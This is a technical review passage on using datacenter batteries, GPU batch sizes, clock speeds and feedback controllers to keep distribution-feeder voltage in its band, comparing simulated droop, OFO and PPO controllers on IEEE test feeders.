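Mao and colleagues tested whether batteries could both keep the voltage inside its band and smooth it. They simulated a modified version of the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a standard test network with uneven loads on its three phases. Three datacenters sat at the ends of the lines, each drawing 1 to 4 MW. Each had a battery beside it with 500 kW of power per phase and 200 kWh of storage. The load profile came from measurements of GPUs running a Llama 3.1 language model.

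The controller uses online feedback optimization (OFO), which improves its settings step by step from live measurements instead of relying on an exact grid model. In simplified form, it tries to minimize

a·‖v − v_prev‖² + b·‖p‖² + c·‖q‖²

where v and v_prev list the squared voltages now and one step earlier, p and q are the batteries' active and reactive outputs, and a, b and c are weights. The term with a penalizes voltage swings, and the other two penalize heavy use of the batteries.

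Every tenth of a second, the controller compares the measured voltages and battery charge with their limits. It assigns each limit a penalty that grows for as long as the limit is violated. It then changes each battery's output by a small step in the direction that should reduce the total penalty, which it finds using the resistance and reactance tables of the linear feeder model. If the new setting would exceed the inverter's rating, the controller uses the nearest setting within the rating. Errors in the tables mostly affect the size of the steps rather than their direction, and the controller can check from the next measurement whether a step worked.

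For comparison, the researchers ran the same controller without the smoothing term. They also tested a simpler local rule in which each battery responds only to the voltage at its own bus.

| | No control | OFO | OFO without smoothing | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated violation (pu) | 15.60 | 0.076 | 1.029 | 0.676 |
| Standard deviation of voltage (pu) | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
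| Highest minus lowest voltage (pu) | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.111 | 0.088 |

OFO removed more than 99% of the accumulated violation. The local rule did well at first and had the narrowest voltage range, but it did not account for how full the batteries were. They gradually filled up, and from minute 23 the voltage rose above the upper limit. OFO kept all three batteries near half charge.

The accumulated violation is a sum in pu rather than pu·s, so it can't be compared directly with the integral voltage violation in other studies. The figures exclude the first two minutes, when the controllers were still settling.

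I would be wary of the load profile.

The measurements come from a single server with eight GPUs, and the researchers chose them because they fluctuate strongly. Scaling them up to 4 MW assumes that the power draw of hundreds of servers rises and falls together, whereas fluctuations across separate inference servers partly cancel out. The simulated load therefore behaves more like training than like a real inference site.

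The standard version of the feeder runs at 4.16 kV, where three datacenters at full power would draw about 1,750 amperes. That is roughly three times what utilities commonly build a feeder to carry, but the study sets no limit on line current. It also assumes that the batteries respond instantly and that capacitor banks beside the datacenters stay on all the time. Those capacitors may have caused some of the overvoltage that the batteries then corrected. The results are good evidence that the control method works, but they don't show what size of battery a real feeder needs.

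### A battery-equipped datacenter under repeated dips

The National Laboratory of the Rockies tested a different use of batteries, which is to keep a datacenter's load on the grid through a disturbance. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of StabiliGrid, a design by the datacenter company Verrus. The researchers connected physical control hardware to a real-time simulation of the grid and the datacenter, and recreated the series of voltage dips that hit Northern Virginia in July 2024, each of which went below 0.7 pu.

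During a voltage dip, the UPS powered the servers while the large battery discharged, so the site drew less from the grid. When the voltage recovered, the servers were still on the UPS, and an ordinary site's draw from the grid would have stayed low. Here, the battery began to charge in place of the servers' load, and the site's total draw returned to its earlier level within 100 milliseconds. The battery stopped charging as the UPS transferred the servers back to the grid.

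The design also replaces the rule that disconnects a site after three dips. Its protection is based on how deep each dip is, how long it lasts and how fast the voltage recovers.

In a second test, the researchers raised the voltage to 1.1 pu for one second. The battery absorbed power in proportion to the excess voltage, the UPS supported the servers, and the site returned to normal without further oscillation. Because the voltage rise was artificial, the test shows how the site reacts, but not how far its battery would lower the voltage on a real feeder.

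A recovery in 100 milliseconds would be well within the two seconds that PJM's draft rule allows. But Talukdar and colleagues don't give the size of the site or the battery, which matters because a battery must be able to charge at 5 MW to replace the load of 5 MW of servers, although ten seconds of charging at that rate needs only 14 kWh of empty storage. Verrus employees co-wrote the report, and the company paid for part of the work. A trial at a working datacenter would be more convincing.

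### Dedicated feeders and stronger lines

A utility can also give a datacenter its own feeder. The 5 MW datacenter in the worked example would then share only the substation bus with its neighbours. Behind a typical 20 MVA substation transformer, it would lower the bus voltage by less than 1%, compared with 5% at the end of the shared line. Training swings would affect the neighbours even less, because the swings are mostly active power and a transformer has little resistance. The voltage would still drop by the full amount along the datacenter's own line, but its owner could correct that without affecting other customers.

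Halving the example line's resistance with thicker wires cuts the datacenter's voltage drop only from 5% to 3.5%. Doubling the line voltage to about 25 kV cuts the drop to a quarter, but the utility has to replace or reconnect the transformers along the line. The Rural Utilities Service's *Bulletin 1724D-105* says such conversions are economical at the right time but strain the budget if done too early.

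Stronger lines limit voltage changes instantly and need no controller. They also carry more current, a benefit that regulators and STATCOMs don't provide. But they are expensive and take time to build, and the utility may be left with an underused line if the datacenter closes or never reaches its planned size.

### Which problems this equipment solves unaided

Regulators and capacitors can handle voltage that drifts over many minutes if they have enough range left. An inference site whose load follows the time of day should rarely need anything else, especially if the utility coordinates these devices.

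Tap changers are too slow to correct voltage changes that take less than a minute, but a modest inverter could act until they respond. In the worked example, the voltage falls to 0.93 pu when the datacenter starts up and rises to 1.07 pu when it disconnects on a sunny day. In either case, about 1.6 Mvar would keep the voltage at the edge of the permitted band until the regulator changes taps. The inverter would have to stay connected to the feeder when the datacenter disconnects, and workload control can't replace it in that case.

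Correcting flicker from training takes about 1.2 Mvar on the same line, but the inverter must follow each swing within a few hundredths of a second.

The case for workload control is therefore strongest on feeders that have only slow equipment, or where the line is so resistive that reactive power has little effect on voltage. Workload control can also help where the wires are overloaded. Reactive support can't let those wires carry more megawatts, so until the utility builds more capacity, the site has to use less power or run partly from a battery.

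## What a datacenter can adjust while it runs

A datacenter can support a feeder's voltage through workload control only as far as it can change its power without failing its users. Its operators have six main ways to change its power, which differ widely in speed and in how much they degrade service for users.

| Means | Response time | Possible change in power | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
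| Batch size | Under a second to tens of seconds | About 8–36% of the GPUs' peak in the cases below | Queues when it falls, slower answers when it rises |
| GPU clock frequency | Usually milliseconds to tenths of a second | About a third for a fivefold cut, in one test | Small for generating answers in small batches, large for reading prompts |
| Power cap | Under a second | None until the cap is below the actual draw | From none to a threefold slowdown |
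| Number of model servers | Minutes | Nearly all the power of each server switched off | None if the other servers have room, otherwise queues |
| Pausing training | Seconds, or longer if the job saves first | Most of the job's power | Later completion, sometimes lost work |
| Moving work to another site | Seconds to minutes | Up to the whole variable inference load | Slight delay if the other site has room |

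Chung and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both build their proposals on batch size, because an operator can change it without restarting any servers.

### Why a larger batch draws more power

A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the GPUs process the whole prompt at once. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, usually for a batch of requests together. The GPUs fetch the model's weights from memory once per decoding step for the whole batch, so an extra request adds arithmetic but little memory traffic.

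In *PowerSlider*, a study of serving language models under a changing power limit, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that a GPU performs about one arithmetic operation per byte fetched for each request in the batch. An A100 can perform about 156 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte. A batch of 8 therefore uses at most about 5% of its arithmetic capacity and a batch of 128 at most about 80%, and the circuits draw more power when they are busier.

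A larger batch also makes each step slower, because the GPU has more arithmetic to do and has to read the stored context of more conversations. Every request gets one token per step, so everyone in the batch waits longer between tokens. One equation connects the quantities:

token throughput = batch size / inter-token latency

Suppose a step takes 20 milliseconds with 16 requests and 40 milliseconds with 128. With 128 requests, each answer arrives at half the speed, but the server produces 3,200 tokens per second instead of 800.

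Lowering the batch size to relieve an undervoltage speeds up the requests still in the batch but makes others wait for a place. Inter-token latency is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Liang (2026), in *Inference as Flexibility*, simulated a 150 MW site that cut its batch size from 256 to 8 while a training job started up. Mean inter-token latency improved from 33.8 to 31.2 milliseconds, but throughput fell by 29%.

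Liang and colleagues assume that a new batch size takes effect almost immediately. That is reasonable for an increase if requests are waiting. For a decrease, the server must either interrupt some requests or let them finish. A 500-token answer at 40 milliseconds per token takes 20 seconds, so a site that lets requests finish would respond more slowly than in the simulations.

### Curves fitted to H100 measurements

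To choose a batch size, a controller needs to know how much power each change will add or remove. Liang and colleagues fitted curves to data from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which measures the power and speed of AI models on real GPUs. They used measurements of five Llama and Qwen models on H100s. With b as the batch size and x = log₂ b, each doubling of the batch adds 1 to x, and the curves are

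- power: p(x) = P_max / (1 + e^(−k_p(x − x_p))) + p₀
- inter-token latency: l(x) = L_max / (1 + e^(−k_l(x − x_l))) + l₀
- throughput: r(x) = R_max / (1 + e^(−k_r(x − x_r))) + r₀

These are logistic curves, which rise in an S shape. For power, p₀ is the level at the bottom, P_max is the height of the rise, x_p is its midpoint and k_p is its steepness. The parameters of the other two curves have the same roles.

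Because of the curve's shape, the power added by doubling the batch size depends on the starting point. If P_max were 300 W and k_p were 1, a doubling centred on the midpoint would add about 73 W per model server, while one that began three doublings above the midpoint would add about 9 W. Larger models draw more power and reach the flat part of the curve at smaller batches.

The curves hold only within the range that the benchmark measured. If throughput levels off, latency must keep growing in proportion to batch size under the equation above, but the fitted latency curve levels off too. The curves also describe averages over whole runs. Liang and colleagues found that individual latencies have a long upper tail, which generally widens as the batch grows, so some users get slow answers even when the average latency meets the target.

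### Clock frequency and power caps

An operator can also slow the GPU's clock. A slower clock lets the chip run at a lower internal voltage, so engineers call the technique dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). The power used in switching circuits is proportional to the square of that voltage times the frequency. Since voltage and frequency rise together, Li and colleagues model the power of a GPU at frequency f as

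P(f) = c₂f³ + c₁f + c₀

The constant c₀ covers leakage, memory and other power consumption that the clock doesn't affect. It was about 40% of nominal power on the test hardware, so lowering the clock couldn't reduce power below that level.

Chen and Zhang instead assume that GPU power is proportional to frequency. On the A100, whose clock runs from 210 to 1,410 MHz, that would allow an 85% cut in power. The real range is probably much smaller. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* that slowing an H200's clock fivefold reduced decoding power by only about a third. They tested small models that left the GPU idle much of the time, so power might fall further on a busier GPU.

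GPUs can usually change clock frequency fast enough for a controller that acts once a second. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) reports average switching times of 8.4 milliseconds on the A100, 32 on the GH200 and 121 on the older V100, though some changes took seconds. An earlier test, *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025), found that most of the GH200's worst-case times were below 100 milliseconds.

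How much a lower clock speed slows responses depends on what the GPU is doing. Prefill slows almost in proportion to the clock. On an A100, decoding in batches of up to 128 maintained its throughput at clock speeds as low as about 810 MHz, or 57% of the maximum, because memory was the bottleneck. With batches of 256 or more, any cut in frequency reduced throughput. In Chen and Zhang's simulations, the gentlest of three control settings delayed queries by an average of 0.3 seconds with one datacenter on the feeder and 1.4 seconds with five. The strongest setting delayed them by an average of 11.2 seconds with one datacenter and 17.5 seconds with five.

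A power cap is a ceiling in watts, and the GPU lowers its clock only when it would otherwise exceed that ceiling. During decoding, the cap often has no effect because the GPU already draws less. In most of Ma and colleagues' tests, an H200 rated at 700 W drew 147 to 292 W, and caps from 280 to 700 W changed throughput by less than 3%. With large batches and long answers, the GPU drew more power, and a 280 W cap cut throughput by up to 44%. Their software left pauses between operations, so a well-tuned server would probably reach the cap sooner.

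Once a power cap begins to limit a GPU, throughput can drop abruptly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on a single reasoning request, which drew about 420 W per GPU. A 400 W cap did not slow the GPUs, but a 300 W cap cut throughput by a factor of 3.1. A datacenter operator who sets caps without measuring the draw could fail to reduce the load on the feeder or could slow the service badly.

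Power caps are more predictable for training, which runs GPUs close to their limits. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested large matrix multiplications on H100s and H200s and found that each step up in the cap between 500 and 700 W improved performance by only about 10%. An operator can therefore cut power near the top of that range with little loss of performance.

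Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured this trade-off in 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s, with caps from 200 to 700 W. They define a power flexibility index as

PFI = average of (fractional fall in power / fractional fall in throughput)

where the average is over the caps tested. A PFI of 1 means that a job slows in proportion to its power. All the jobs were between 1.10 and 2.67, so none slowed faster than that.

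The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 2.10 for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of them. At those values, a 30% power cut would slow the dense job by about 24% and the MoE job by about 14%. The two differ because a power cap slows the H200's arithmetic but not its memory, and the MoE jobs depended more on memory. The team measured only GPU power. It works at Emerald AI, which sells software for flexible datacenters.

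### Fewer servers, paused training and other sites

Inference sites run many copies of a model, called replicas, each on one or more GPUs. If an operator switches some off, power and throughput fall roughly in proportion, and the remaining replicas generate tokens at the same speed. This also removes the fixed power draw that lowering the clock frequency doesn't reduce. But a replica has to finish its requests or hand them over before it stops. Li and colleagues therefore reassign replicas every five minutes and use clock frequency for faster changes.

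A scheduler can act sooner if it leaves the servers on and delays some requests. In *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, Sun and Ding (2026) simulated a scheduler that decides within milliseconds which requests to process, so that total power follows a grid signal updated every two to four seconds. They report that power tracked the signal accurately without compromising service targets. The method needs requests that can wait, and they argue that tasks such as transcribing speech can tolerate a delay of several seconds.

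Pausing a training job can sharply reduce a datacenter's power draw at once. Chung and colleagues simulate a job with 2,400 GPUs drawing up to 400 W each, or 0.96 MW in total. Pausing it would eliminate most of that draw, though idle GPUs would still use some power.

The paused job must resume from its last checkpoint. If it saves every 30 minutes, an unannounced pause loses 15 minutes of work on average, which is 600 GPU-hours for a job of this size. *Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (2026) adds that saving and restoring take time, power and shared storage capacity. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) allows shutdowns only at checkpoints and assumes that jobs can restart within 15 minutes. Pausing therefore suits an hours-long shortage better than a minute-long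 voltage dip. For short events, a power cap would slow the job without stopping it.

The simplest way to move inference elsewhere is to send new requests to another site. Power at the first site then falls as its current requests finish. Moving a request midway requires copying its stored context. Li and colleagues put the size of that context at 1.3 gigabytes for a 4,000-token chain of reasoning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The fast links inside their cluster could send it in about 0.12 seconds, but thousands of such transfers between sites would take far longer.

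The receiving site also needs idle GPUs and spare capacity on its own feeder. Sun and Ding review earlier studies of moving work between datacenters, but those studies mainly covered ways to lower electricity costs, so they contain little about voltage.

### How much power batch size can move

Chung and colleagues measure a site's flexibility by its feasible power range, the gap between the highest and lowest power it can draw while meeting its latency target. With batch size as the only control, the largest acceptable batch sets the top of the range and the smallest sets the bottom. For a fair comparison, they chose the number of replicas so that every configuration peaked at about 3 MW. These are the cases for which they give figures:

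| Model and GPU | GPUs per replica | Latency target | Feasible power range | Share of 3.12 MW peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B A3B, H100 | 2 | 100 ms | 1.12 MW | 36% |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B, BF16, B200 | 4 | 100 ms | 0.60 MW | 19% |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B, H100 | 1 | 100 ms | 0.58 MW | 19% |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B, BF16, H100 | 8 | 100 ms | 0.55 MW | 18% |
| Qwen 3 32B, H100 | 1 | 50 ms | 0.32 MW | 10% |
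| Qwen 3 235B A22B, FP8, B200 | 4 | 100 ms | 0.27 MW | 9% |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B, FP8, H100 | 8 | 100 ms | 0.24 MW | 8% |

The first number in each name is the model's total parameter count in billions. In the MoE models, the number after "A" is how many billion parameters are active for each token.

**Model size.** Among five models on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU, the small Qwen 3 8B had the widest range. The 32B model reaches the 50-millisecond target at a batch of 128 instead of 256, which lowers the top of its range. The 235B model keeps its GPUs busy even at the smallest batch, which raises the bottom of its range.

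Qwen 3 30B A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but the tokens in a batch go to many different parts of the model. The GPU is therefore busier at small batches than with the dense 8B model, and its minimum power is higher.

**Precision.** BF16 stores each parameter in two bytes and FP8 in one. FP8 therefore halves the parameter data the GPU must fetch, so at small batches the GPU spends more of its time on arithmetic and its minimum power is higher. Across three BF16/FP8 pairs, the power range was 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide with BF16. Chung and colleagues say that FP8 gives higher throughput, but in their figures for the two pairs in the table, BF16 had the higher throughput under voltage control. On the H100, BF16 produced 0.36 million tokens per second and FP8 0.25 million. It is therefore unclear whether choosing BF16 for its flexibility reduces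 throughput.

**Parallelism.** Spreading each replica over more GPUs leaves each GPU with less work at small batch sizes. Going from one H100 to two nearly doubled the range of the 30B model, though the one-GPU version missed its latency target 23% of the time under voltage control. Doubling the GPUs also helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on the B200. It barely helped the 235B model, whose GPUs stayed busy.

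**GPU type.** Qwen 3 32B takes up about 65 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory in BF16. The rest holds the context of at most 32 requests, so the operator can choose only batches of 8, 16 or 32. This lets a controller vary power by only 0.32 MW. On the worked example's line, where a megawatt changes the voltage by about 1%, that changes the voltage by half of one regulator step. The B200 has 192 gigabytes, which allows batches up to the latency limit. Memory doesn't limit the batch size for Qwen 3 8B, but the B200 still gives a wider power range because small batches leave more of its larger computing capacity idle.

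A wide range of adjustment doesn't show that a site is efficient, because it partly reflects GPUs that do little work at small batch sizes. Operators will probably choose models and hardware to suit their customers and costs, and the flexibility available to the feeder will depend on those choices.

### Fixed load, service contracts and short queues

Chung and colleagues model cooling and other supporting equipment as a constant 30 to 50% of a site's consumption, and Liang's 150 MW simulation uses 35%. In practice, cooling would gradually follow the computing load.

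The 3 MW peak in the comparisons apparently excludes this fixed load. For Qwen 3 8B, that peak corresponds to 4,800 H100s at 650 W each, which is close to the GPU's maximum. The same model site has another 1.5 MW of fixed load, so the 0.32 MW range would be about 7% of the site's full draw.

Contracts limit how much of the range an operator can use, since customers pay for a certain speed. Li and colleagues propose a flexible contract that lets latency rise to α times its normal limit for at most a fraction ρ of a grid event. With α = 2 and ρ = 0.4, latency could reach twice its normal limit for up to 40% of the event. Google already sells a cheaper tier of its Gemini models with slower and less predictable responses, so some customers accept such terms.

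In a simulation with 128 GPUs and a heavy load of reasoning requests, Li and colleagues cut the power limit by 30%. Their system answered 78.3% of the strict and flexible requests on time, compared with 47.6% for the best alternative. But the simulation let another 40% of the traffic wait up to 24 hours, which is generous for a service that mostly answers people in conversation.

A site that normally runs its largest acceptable batch for throughput can reduce its power but can't increase it. In Liang's simulation, inference could offset much of the rise in power when training started, but less of the fall when training stopped. Similarly, adjusting clock speeds and power caps can raise power only if the operator has been holding it down.

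A datacenter also needs enough work to increase its power. The batch-size setting is only a maximum, and Liang and colleagues note that the actual batch stays near it only while requests keep arriving. Suppose a server receives two requests a second and takes ten seconds to answer each. About 20 requests run at once, so raising the maximum from 32 to 256 changes nothing. Lowering it to 16 reduces power, but the server then finishes only about 1.6 requests a second, and the queue grows by 24 a minute. Even with a long queue, raising the maximum may not increase power if another part of the server is the bottleneck. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) lists slow CPUs and a shortage of memory among the causes of underused GPUs.

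In the simulation by Liang and colleagues, the voltage rises because demand for inference falls, and the controller responds by increasing the batch size. A real site would need extra requests to fill those batches just as its users were sending fewer, which weakens the case for using inference to counter overvoltage.

*Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes starting delay-tolerant tasks on underused inference GPUs to offset the drop in power whenever a training job saves a checkpoint. A site could also start such tasks to counter overvoltage, provided it has some waiting when the voltage rises.

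## Controllers that tie datacenter workload to feeder voltage

A datacenter operator willing to change batch size or clock speed needs a rule for when to change it and by how much. Chen and Zhang propose a rule that slows the GPUs' clocks. Two overlapping teams at the University of Michigan (Liang et al. and Chung et al.) instead propose rules that change the batch size of language models. All the results so far come from simulations.

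### One control cycle

In the simulations by Liang and colleagues, the controller acts once a second. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The controller reads the voltage on each phase at every bus of the feeder, and the average inter-token latency of each language model at the site.
2. It compares the readings with their limits, which are 0.95 to 1.05 pu for voltage and 60 to 140 milliseconds for latency, depending on the model. From the differences it computes a correction for each model.
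3. It rounds the result to a permitted batch size (8, 16, 32 and so on up to 512) and sends it to the servers.
4. A second later it measures again. If the change was too small, the voltage is still outside its band and the controller makes another change.

The last step lets the controller work with a rough model of how the feeder responds, but the controller can't react to a violation until it has begun.

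Like the fitted curves, the Michigan controllers use x = log₂ b, where b is the batch size. The controllers differ from one another in how they compute the correction in step 2.

### A droop rule for batch size

The simplest rule that Chung and colleagues test uses only the worst voltages on the feeder. Let ε₋ be how far the lowest voltage is below 0.95 pu, and ε₊ how far the highest is above 1.05 pu. Either is zero if there is no such violation. Every second, the rule changes each model's x:

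x ← x − K · (ε₋ − ε₊)

with K = 50. If the lowest voltage is 0.94 pu and no voltage is too high, x falls by 0.5. A batch of 128 has x = 7, so x becomes 6.5, or about 91 requests, and the nearest permitted size is 64. The rule ignores very small violations so that the batch size doesn't flip back and forth. It also never raises the batch size of a model that is already over its latency target.

This rule adds each second's correction to the earlier ones, unlike ordinary droop control. Once the voltage is back in the band, the correction is zero and the batch size stays where it is. As the rule is written, only an overvoltage makes the batch size grow again, so a site could keep serving small batches long after an undervoltage has passed. This probably explains much of the throughput that droop loses in the results below.

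The rule also works poorly when a feeder has undervoltage and overvoltage at the same time. If one street is 0.01 pu too low and another is 0.01 pu too high, the two terms cancel and the controller does nothing. When several datacenters share a feeder, each one responds to the worst voltage anywhere on it, even at a bus where that datacenter can barely affect the voltage.

### Chen and Zhang's clock-speed rule

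Chen and Zhang designed a controller that needs only the voltage at the datacenter's own bus, because many distribution systems have no real-time communication. In terms of consumption, their rule is

P = P_ref + k_p · (V − 1) + α · S

Here P_ref is the power the site's work would normally need, V is the voltage in pu, and S is a running total of the power the site has held back. At 0.97 pu the middle term is negative, so the site lowers its clock speed and draws less power. The last term raises power later so the site can finish the delayed work, since the researchers require the site to use the same total energy as it would without control. The fastest and slowest clock settings limit P. A separate loop adjusts reactive power through the site's power electronics.

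Unlike the batch-size rule, this one always pulls the voltage towards 1.00 pu, so it can delay users' requests even when the voltage is not at risk of crossing a limit.

The researchers simulated a modified 123-bus feeder with one to five datacenters at random buses, each peaking at up to 280 kW. Other buses had inverters that supplied reactive power. To model each site's load, the researchers scaled up the load of one server with eight A100 GPUs running a Llama model. The controller received each site's load one second in advance.

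With five datacenters and k_p = 10, the average voltage deviation from nominal was 0.024 pu, compared with 0.034 pu when only the inverters acted. More than 97% of the buses stayed within 5% of nominal throughout. But raising k_p reduced the deviation only slightly. With one datacenter, raising it from 1 to 20 cut the average deviation from 0.020 to 0.019 pu, while the average query delay became almost 40 times as long. With five datacenters, the deviation fell from 0.028 to 0.024 pu at k_p = 10 and no further at 20.

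The sites may be too small to do more. On the worked example's line, switching off a 280 kW site would raise the voltage by about 0.3%, so most of the 2% average deviation with one datacenter must come from the rest of the feeder. Real sites could probably do less, because slowing the clock cuts power less than the study assumes. Chen and Zhang have not proved that the voltage settles when many of these controllers act together, though it did in all their simulations.

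### Online feedback optimization

The controller that did best in the Michigan studies uses online feedback optimization (OFO), the method that Mao and colleagues applied to batteries. Its goal is throughput, and it treats voltage and latency as limits. It looks for the batch sizes that maximize

α · Σ r_i(x_i) − β · Σ (x_i − x_i,prev)²

subject to

- 0.95 ≤ v ≤ 1.05 pu at every bus and phase
- l_i(x_i) ≤ L_i for every model i
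- x_i between the smallest and largest permitted batch

The functions r_i and l_i are the fitted throughput and latency curves, and L_i is the latency target. The weight α sets the importance of throughput, and β penalizes abrupt changes from the previous setting.

As in the battery study, the controller keeps a running penalty, or multiplier, for each limit and updates it from the measurements. With the step sizes that both studies use for voltage and latency, the updates are

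λ_low ← max(0, λ_low + 0.95 − v)

λ_high ← max(0, λ_high + v − 1.05)

μ_i ← max(0, μ_i + l_i − L_i)

If a bus stays at 0.94 pu for ten seconds, its multiplier λ_low grows by 0.01 each second to 0.10. If the voltage then recovers to 0.96 pu, λ_low takes another ten seconds to return to zero. The response to a small violation therefore strengthens while the violation persists and fades gradually after the voltage recovers.

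The controller then moves each x_i a small step:

x_i ← x_i + ρ · [α · r_i′ − k · s_i · p_i′ − μ_i · l_i′ − 2β · (x_i − x_i,prev)]

The primes denote the slopes of the fitted curves for throughput, power and latency, ρ is the step size, and k is a scaling constant. To compute s_i, which connects model i's power to the feeder, the controller multiplies λ_high − λ_low for each measured voltage by the change in that voltage per extra unit of model i's power, then sums the products. During an undervoltage, both factors are negative, so s_i is positive and the batch shrinks. During an overvoltage, s_i is negative and the batch grows.

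This rule avoids both weaknesses of the droop rule. Each bus has its own multiplier, so a low voltage at one bus doesn't cancel a high one at another, and a site responds mainly to the buses it can influence. The throughput term also raises the batch size again once the voltage has recovered. The power slope p_i′ directs the cuts towards models whose power falls most when their batch shrinks. If all of a model's servers are on one phase, the controller can correct that phase separately.

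But OFO needs much more information. The operator must measure power, latency and throughput at each batch size in advance. The controller also needs the sensitivity of every voltage to the datacenter's power. Liang and colleagues calculate this sensitivity from the resistance and reactance of the lines. Chung and colleagues estimate it by changing the datacenter's power slightly (10 to 100 kW, depending on the feeder) and recording how each voltage changes.

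Such a probe works well in a simulator, but on the example line 10 kW would move the voltage by only 0.01%, and ordinary changes in the neighbours' load would hide that. A real controller would need larger probes or the utility's model of the feeder.

### A controller that learns by trial and error

Chung and colleagues also trained a neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. Every second, the network receives a description of the feeder's voltages and the state of each language model. For each model it chooses to lower the batch size by one step, hold it or raise it by one step. It then receives a reward

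reward = −w_V · V + w_T · T − w_L · L − w_S · S

where V is the sum of the squared voltage excursions, T is throughput as a share of each model's maximum, L is the amount by which latency exceeds its target, and S is the size of the batch changes. PPO adjusts the network so that choices that led to better rewards than expected become more likely, and it limits how far each update can shift the network's behaviour.

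On the 13-bus feeder, the voltage weight w_V is 5,000 and the throughput weight w_T is 0.05. A single measuring point that is 0.01 pu outside the band for one second therefore adds a penalty of 0.5, twice the reward for running all five models at full throughput for that second. Doubling w_V to 10,000 raised the average violation in tests from 1.28 to 1.65 pu·s.

Once trained, the network needs no fitted curves or sensitivity estimates. But training took 2 to 5 million one-second steps, equivalent to 23 to 58 days of operation, and began with erratic changes in batch size that no utility would accept on a live feeder. An operator would therefore have to train the network in a simulator of that feeder. The researchers trained a separate network for each feeder and did not test whether one could work on another.

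### A 5 MW datacenter on the 13-bus feeder

Liang and colleagues tested OFO in an hour-long simulation of the IEEE 13-bus feeder with one datacenter of about 5 MW. The datacenter had 900 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Two-thirds of them served five Llama and Qwen models, and the rest ran a training job from 1,000 to 2,000 seconds into the simulation. Demand for inference fell steadily between 2,500 and 3,000 seconds.

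The study measures the integral voltage violation, which adds up every excursion over time and over all measured points. One point at 0.94 pu for 100 seconds counts as 1 pu·s, and ten such points count as 10 pu·s. These are the results in the revised version of the paper:

| | Time in violation | Lowest voltage | Highest voltage | Integral violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 994 s | 0.9352 pu | 1.0431 pu | 30.86 pu·s |
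| Voltage regulator only | 1,005 s | 0.9352 pu | 1.0568 pu | 22.15 pu·s |
| Batch-size control only | 62 s | 0.9452 pu | 1.0445 pu | 0.085 pu·s |

Batch-size control removed 99.7% of the violation. When training started, the controller cut batch sizes sharply, and most of the remaining excursions were tiny. When neither voltage nor latency was a problem, it raised batch sizes to increase throughput. Towards the end of the hour, with fewer servers active, average latency fluctuated more and the latency targets determined the batch sizes.

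In the original version, from February 2026, the figures were 31.57 pu·s with no control, 43.74 with the regulator only and 0.057 with batch-size control. The benefit of batch-size control is nearly the same in both versions. The regulator alone raised the figure in the first version and lowered it somewhat in the second, so its effect evidently depends a lot on the details of how it behaves.

Even with batch-size control, the lowest voltage in the February version was 0.935 pu, because the controller acts only after it measures the dip. In the revised version, the lowest voltage was 0.945 pu, which is still a violation. A feedback controller can make the first dip shallower only if the training job ramps up gradually or the site is drawing less power when the job starts.

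The regulator performed poorly mainly because it had to wait. The study didn't allow it to move until minute 25 and then required 30 minutes between moves, so the voltage was too low for the first 500 seconds of the training job. The regulator then raised the voltage, but it couldn't reverse that change when the load fell, so the voltage was too high until the regulator could move again at minute 55.

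Liang and colleagues call the 30-minute wait conservative and justify it as a way to limit wear, but utilities usually set regulators to wait about 30 seconds. Three steps of 0.625% would cover the 0.015 pu shortfall, so at 30 seconds per step the regulator would end the undervoltage in about 90 seconds. At the average rate in the uncontrolled case, the violation would total less than 3 pu·s. Batch-size control would still do better, by a factor of perhaps 20 or 30 instead of the 260 in the table.

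The run also does not show that batch-size control relieves overvoltage, although the paper presents it as an example of this. Without control, the voltage never rose above 1.0431 pu, so there was no overvoltage to correct. The only overvoltage in the table came from the delayed regulator, which did not operate in the run with batch-size control. Under OFO's update rule, λ_high stays at zero until a voltage exceeds 1.05 pu, so the larger batches near the end of the run must have had another cause, most likely the throughput term.

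### Three controllers on three feeders

Chung and colleagues provide a broader test. They compared the controllers on the IEEE 13-, 34- and 123-bus feeders, with one, two and four datacenters respectively. For each feeder they used 50 one-hour scenarios with varied solar output, local load, demand for inference and training jobs. In the case without control, the batch size stayed at 128. The table gives the average results, and for PPO the average over five separately trained networks:

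| Feeder | Controller | Violation (pu·s) | Throughput (million tokens/s) | Latency target missed | Batch changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-bus | None | 19.52 | 5.25 | 0% | 0 |
| | Droop | 1.39 | 4.11 | 1.8% | 14.9 |
| | PPO | 1.62 | 4.43 | 3.0% | 22.5 |
| | OFO | 1.04 | 4.17 | 1.9% | 18.5 |
| 34-bus | None | 14.56 | 1.30 | 0% | 0 |
| | Droop | 7.88 | 1.11 | 2.5% | 20.5 |
| | PPO | 5.81 | 1.35 | 3.9% | 17.7 |
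| | OFO | 2.62 | 1.24 | 2.4% | 21.8 |
| 123-bus | None | 35.15 | 1.46 | 0% | 0 |
| | Droop | 29.70 | 1.20 | 0% | 21.4 |
| | PPO | 10.64 | 1.51 | 5.5% | 30.2 |
| | OFO | 5.74 | 1.60 | 2.3% | 30.8 |

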